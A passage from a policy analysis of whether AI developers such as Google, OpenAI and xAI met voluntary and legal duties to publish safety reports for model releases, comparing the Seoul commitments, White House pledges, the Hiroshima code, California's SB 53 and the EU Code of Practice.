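It contains very little on severe risks. Its safety figures, such as a 3.6% reduction in text content policy violations compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, come from automated tests of ordinary behaviour. Google listed evaluations under its safety framework among the tests it had run, but did not publish the results until 28 April, when it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

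For almost five weeks, the public could use the model but couldn't see what Google had found about its most serious risks. That is a fair complaint under paragraph VII if the paragraph applies to each model. Google could have invoked the paragraph's exceptions, but it later published the results, so the exceptions probably wouldn't have justified withholding all of them.

Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March. Google's statement that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI" was therefore accurate but easy to misread as meaning that the institute checked the model before release.

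Under paragraph I, companies "should" consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, their home governments or bodies those governments approve. This wording gives companies a lot of discretion. Because Google's home government is the US government, the text gives UK AISI no special claim to early access. One of the letter's defenders inferred that if UK AISI had no access before release, other outsiders probably had none either. That may be right, but TIME's report doesn't establish when the three private testers received the model. Testing after release can't inform the decision to release, so the charge is reasonable as a complaint about good practice, but it doesn't establish a breach.

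The strongest charge is that Google refused to say whether governments had tested the model. Nolan and Kahn asked Google in April whether it had submitted the model to the British or American institute, and its statement didn't address the question. The 28 April document mentioned outside testers without naming them, and PauseAI found no names or mention of governments in the technical reports that followed up to June. Dissatisfied, PauseAI called a protest for 30 June, which it announced in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* as its biggest so far.

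Google could have met paragraph VIII with a single sentence, such as "we share some models with UK AISI after release", without revealing trade secrets. Its best defence is that paragraph VIII also sets no deadline and covers its models in general, so the company didn't owe reporters an answer about one model. That defence would be more convincing if Google had pointed to a general explanation it had already published. Google answered in August, five months after release, which largely repaired the omission but hardly excuses it.

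In the letter's third demand, the signatories want Google to name, for each release, every government agency and independent tester, and to give the exact timelines of their work. Paragraph VIII doesn't require names or timelines.

### The British government's answers

Members of Parliament asked the British government several times whether Google had kept the Commitments. In *Google* (Clark, 2025), a written answer of 2 July, the junior minister Feryal Clark responded to a request for talks with Google about its compliance. She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

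On 7 July Clark gave the same answer, word for word, when asked instead what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third answer that day, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), repeated most of it after an MP asked how the government would get all the signatories to honour their promises.

None of the answers contains an interpretation of the Commitments. Clark didn't address whether an experimental release is a deployment, when a report is due or whether Google had complied. She changed the subject from the model to the company's framework, which is consistent with the view that the framework was the main promise made in Seoul. But ministers often avoid criticising companies in written answers, so her response is weak evidence of what the government thought the text meant.

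The government was just as reserved in January 2026. An MP said that Google had given UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, for commercial and security reasons. He added that UK AISI aims to publish results where possible. If the government won't say which models it has tested, the public has to rely on the companies to do so, which makes paragraph VIII more important.

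### Deep Research, Grok 4 and Gemini 4 Carbon

OpenAI also published late. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025, and TIME found that the safety report followed 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI gave a similar defence, saying it had tested the tool rigorously before release.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. TIME reported on 29 August that the company had yet to publish any safety report on it, but xAI's own model card for Grok 4 carries the date 20 August. If xAI put the card online that day, the delay was about six weeks, roughly twice as long as Google's for its first card.

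Google has since published more. Its list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, and that month it also published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages, which raises the question of deployment in a new form. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced it on 28 October 2026 as Google's "next frontier model". At first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, through Google's Fairwind Program. Franzen reported that Google wanted to collect feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a broad release, and that it hadn't yet published a technical report. On 10 November Kavukcuoglu (2026),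 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced that Google had opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, described the developers and businesses as paying customers.

Google's reason for the first stage resembles Doshi's defence of experimental releases, but this time access was limited. By the parliamentarians' test of public accessibility, Google deployed Carbon on 10 November. A stricter reading could date the deployment to 28 October, because people outside the company were already using a model with strong hacking abilities. The stricter reading seems better for paragraph I, since even a few users can cause serious harm. The wider release is the more natural starting point for public reporting, because few people could use the model before then.

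Google may be following a similar rule. It gave approved partners access to Argon on 30 September and released it widely on 13 October. Argon's card has the second date, though that could be the date of an update to an earlier version. Carbon's record is less clear. Google DeepMind's list of 23 November has no card for it, almost two weeks after the wider release. But the newest entry on the list is from 5 November, so the missing card proves little, as with Gemini 4 Neon.

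Google seems to have been more forthcoming about outside testing than it was in 2025. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a page in a software directory, paraphrases Google as saying at the October launch that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing. If that paraphrase is accurate, Google volunteered the kind of information about Carbon that reporters couldn't get about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

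## Pledges and laws that name model releases

Ten months before the Seoul summit, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, they "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. This commitment covers reports on individual models, which the Seoul commitments do not, but it sets no deadline for publishing them.

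The July 2023 pledge covers only models beyond "the current industry frontier", a limit OpenAI invoked for GPT-4.1. The pledge's examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. It isn't clear what "current" means. If it means the frontier in July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every serious model released since, including GPT-4.1. If the frontier moves with the industry, as OpenAI seems to assume, the pledge covers only models that beat everything already on the market. Under the White House's September 2023 version, which eight more companies signed, a company has to produce a report whenever a new model significantly outperforms its own best model, but never for a cheaper, less capable one.

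The G7 governments adopted the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. Action 3 uses the same phrase about publicly reporting capabilities, limitations and suitable uses that later appeared in the Seoul commitments. It adds that this should include transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Organisations should keep the reports up to date and include details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. The code is voluntary, and it does not define "significant" or set a date.

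Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had also made the White House pledge, according to the lists in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven, including xAI and Mistral AI, had not. NVIDIA, which joined the Seoul Commitments later, had also made the White House pledge.

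Companies did not sign the Hiroshima code in the same way. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI declared its support for every action in the code. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first organisations to file public reports under it, in April 2025. Those reports are answers to a voluntary survey about an organisation's practices, which the OECD estimates takes three to four hours to complete, and they don't replace a report on each release.

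### What Seoul's silence may mean

The Seoul drafters had two precedents for a promise about releases. Britain, which co-hosted the summit, had agreed to the Hiroshima sentence as a G7 member less than seven months earlier. The eight items on Seoul's best-practice list follow the eight White House headings in order, often word for word, so the drafters almost certainly worked from that document. They copied its heading on public reporting but not the sentence about releases beneath it.

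The Seoul drafters dropped the explanatory paragraphs under all eight headings, including the details on bug bounties and watermarks, so the omission of the sentence on releases looks more like shortening than a decision about its content. The omission is a good reason not to read a precise duty into the list, but only weak evidence that anyone objected to one.

The drafters may instead have taken existing practice for granted. In May 2024, a reader could have found the "current best practices" on public reporting in the White House text. This explanation is plausible for the nine companies that signed both documents, but much less so for the other seven, which would have taken on a detailed duty from a document they had never signed.

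This second reading probably explains the drafting better, but it doesn't establish a duty to document every release. Applying the White House practice to Seoul would also bring in its limit to significant new models above some frontier. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's White House pledge would have given critics a firmer basis than the Seoul commitments. The pledge names public releases, and the model was plausibly in scope because Google said it beat its rivals by meaningful margins.

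A company might reply that the pledge has expired. The signatories intended it to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A company couldn't have made this argument in March 2025, before California had passed its law. The argument is stronger now, although California's law concerns catastrophic risk and doesn't cover the pledge's promises on bias and fairness.

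### How well companies kept the White House promise

If the Seoul commitments relied on existing practice, the quality of that practice matters. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

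Companies did better on public reporting than in most areas, averaging 64% across seven indicators. Anthropic scored 100%, Google 86% and OpenAI 71%. The individual scores of the nine companies that also signed in Seoul average 76%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know what a model can do. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

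These scores are weak evidence of whether companies documented every significant release. For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked only at each company's flagship, and none of the seven indicators concerns when a report came out. A company could score 100% after publishing months late, or after documenting only its flagship. So there was a practice of reporting on leading models by the end of 2024, but its coverage of safety was uneven, and the study can't show that it extended to every release.

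Wang and colleagues blame vague wording for much of their difficulty in scoring. They recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, in an appendix if necessary. They also want companies to report publicly on their progress, for instance six months after signing.

### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It therefore required a public report at each covered deployment.

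The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
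| Trigger | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (over 10²⁶ training operations) | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | By market release, with a short extension in some cases |
| Content | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Risk assessment, safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
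| Audience | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Updates | New report for a substantial modification | Update if the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold; six-monthly check for the most capable models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
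| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties under the Act began in August 2025; the Act set August 2026 as the start of fines |

Large developers under SB 53 are those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. They can put the required information in a system card instead of writing a separate document. A developer may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, much as Seoul's paragraph VII allows. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

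SB 53 lets each large developer decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, but the developer must explain in its framework how it decides. A company could choose a high threshold, but it has to do so publicly, and the state's attorney general can sue if it fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI's 2026 framework does not seem to contain such a test, and it ties its rules on updating reports to the EU's Act.

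California's law is still new, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still advising the state on basic choices such as which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model, so the threshold may change. New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency laws for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

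California and the EU differ most in who reads the report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53's reports are public, while the AI Act's disclosures go directly to regulators. A company could therefore fully meet its EU duties while the public sees only a summary, or nothing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed.

### Two releases under three sets of rules

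GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before either set of rules applied. The table treats them as if they came out today, with the same standing against rival models as in 2025.

| Release | Seoul | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (point release) | Probably no duty | Public report on release day, if over the threshold | Report to the AI Office, if the model has systemic risk |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental release) | Risk assessment before release; public report within a reasonable time | Public report on release day, if over the threshold | Report to the AI Office by release in the EU |

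OpenAI defended GPT-4.1 by saying it wasn't a frontier model. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them, so this defence would fail there if GPT-4.1 passed the threshold, even though other models were better at science and mathematics. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number, and outsiders can't easily check it.

The count also includes the original training of any model that the developer builds on, so even a light update to a covered model exceeds the threshold. The update needs a report only if the modification is substantial. The EU Code is similarly flexible, so neither set of rules requires a new report for every point release.

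The "experimental" label would have helped Google even less under SB 53. The law says a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Google could have said it was collecting feedback, which might work for a small group of testers, but not once it had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users. The first model card would then have been about three weeks late, and it lacked the results on severe risks that SB 53 requires. The fine for a late report would have been trivial for a company of Google's size.

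The AI Act also covers models that companies supply for free as part of their business, so a free preview can count as a market release. But the EU deadline depends on when the model is released in Europe, and GovAI noted in June 2026 that companies have sometimes released frontier models there late or not at all.

### The 2026 Joint Commitment

The newest voluntary pledge, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, does not appear to require publication for each release. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, agreed to it in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points, which cover internal controls, empowered oversight staff, outside assessment and a board-level committee that reviews internal progress reports. As Duball describes them, none involves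 a public report on a new model. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.
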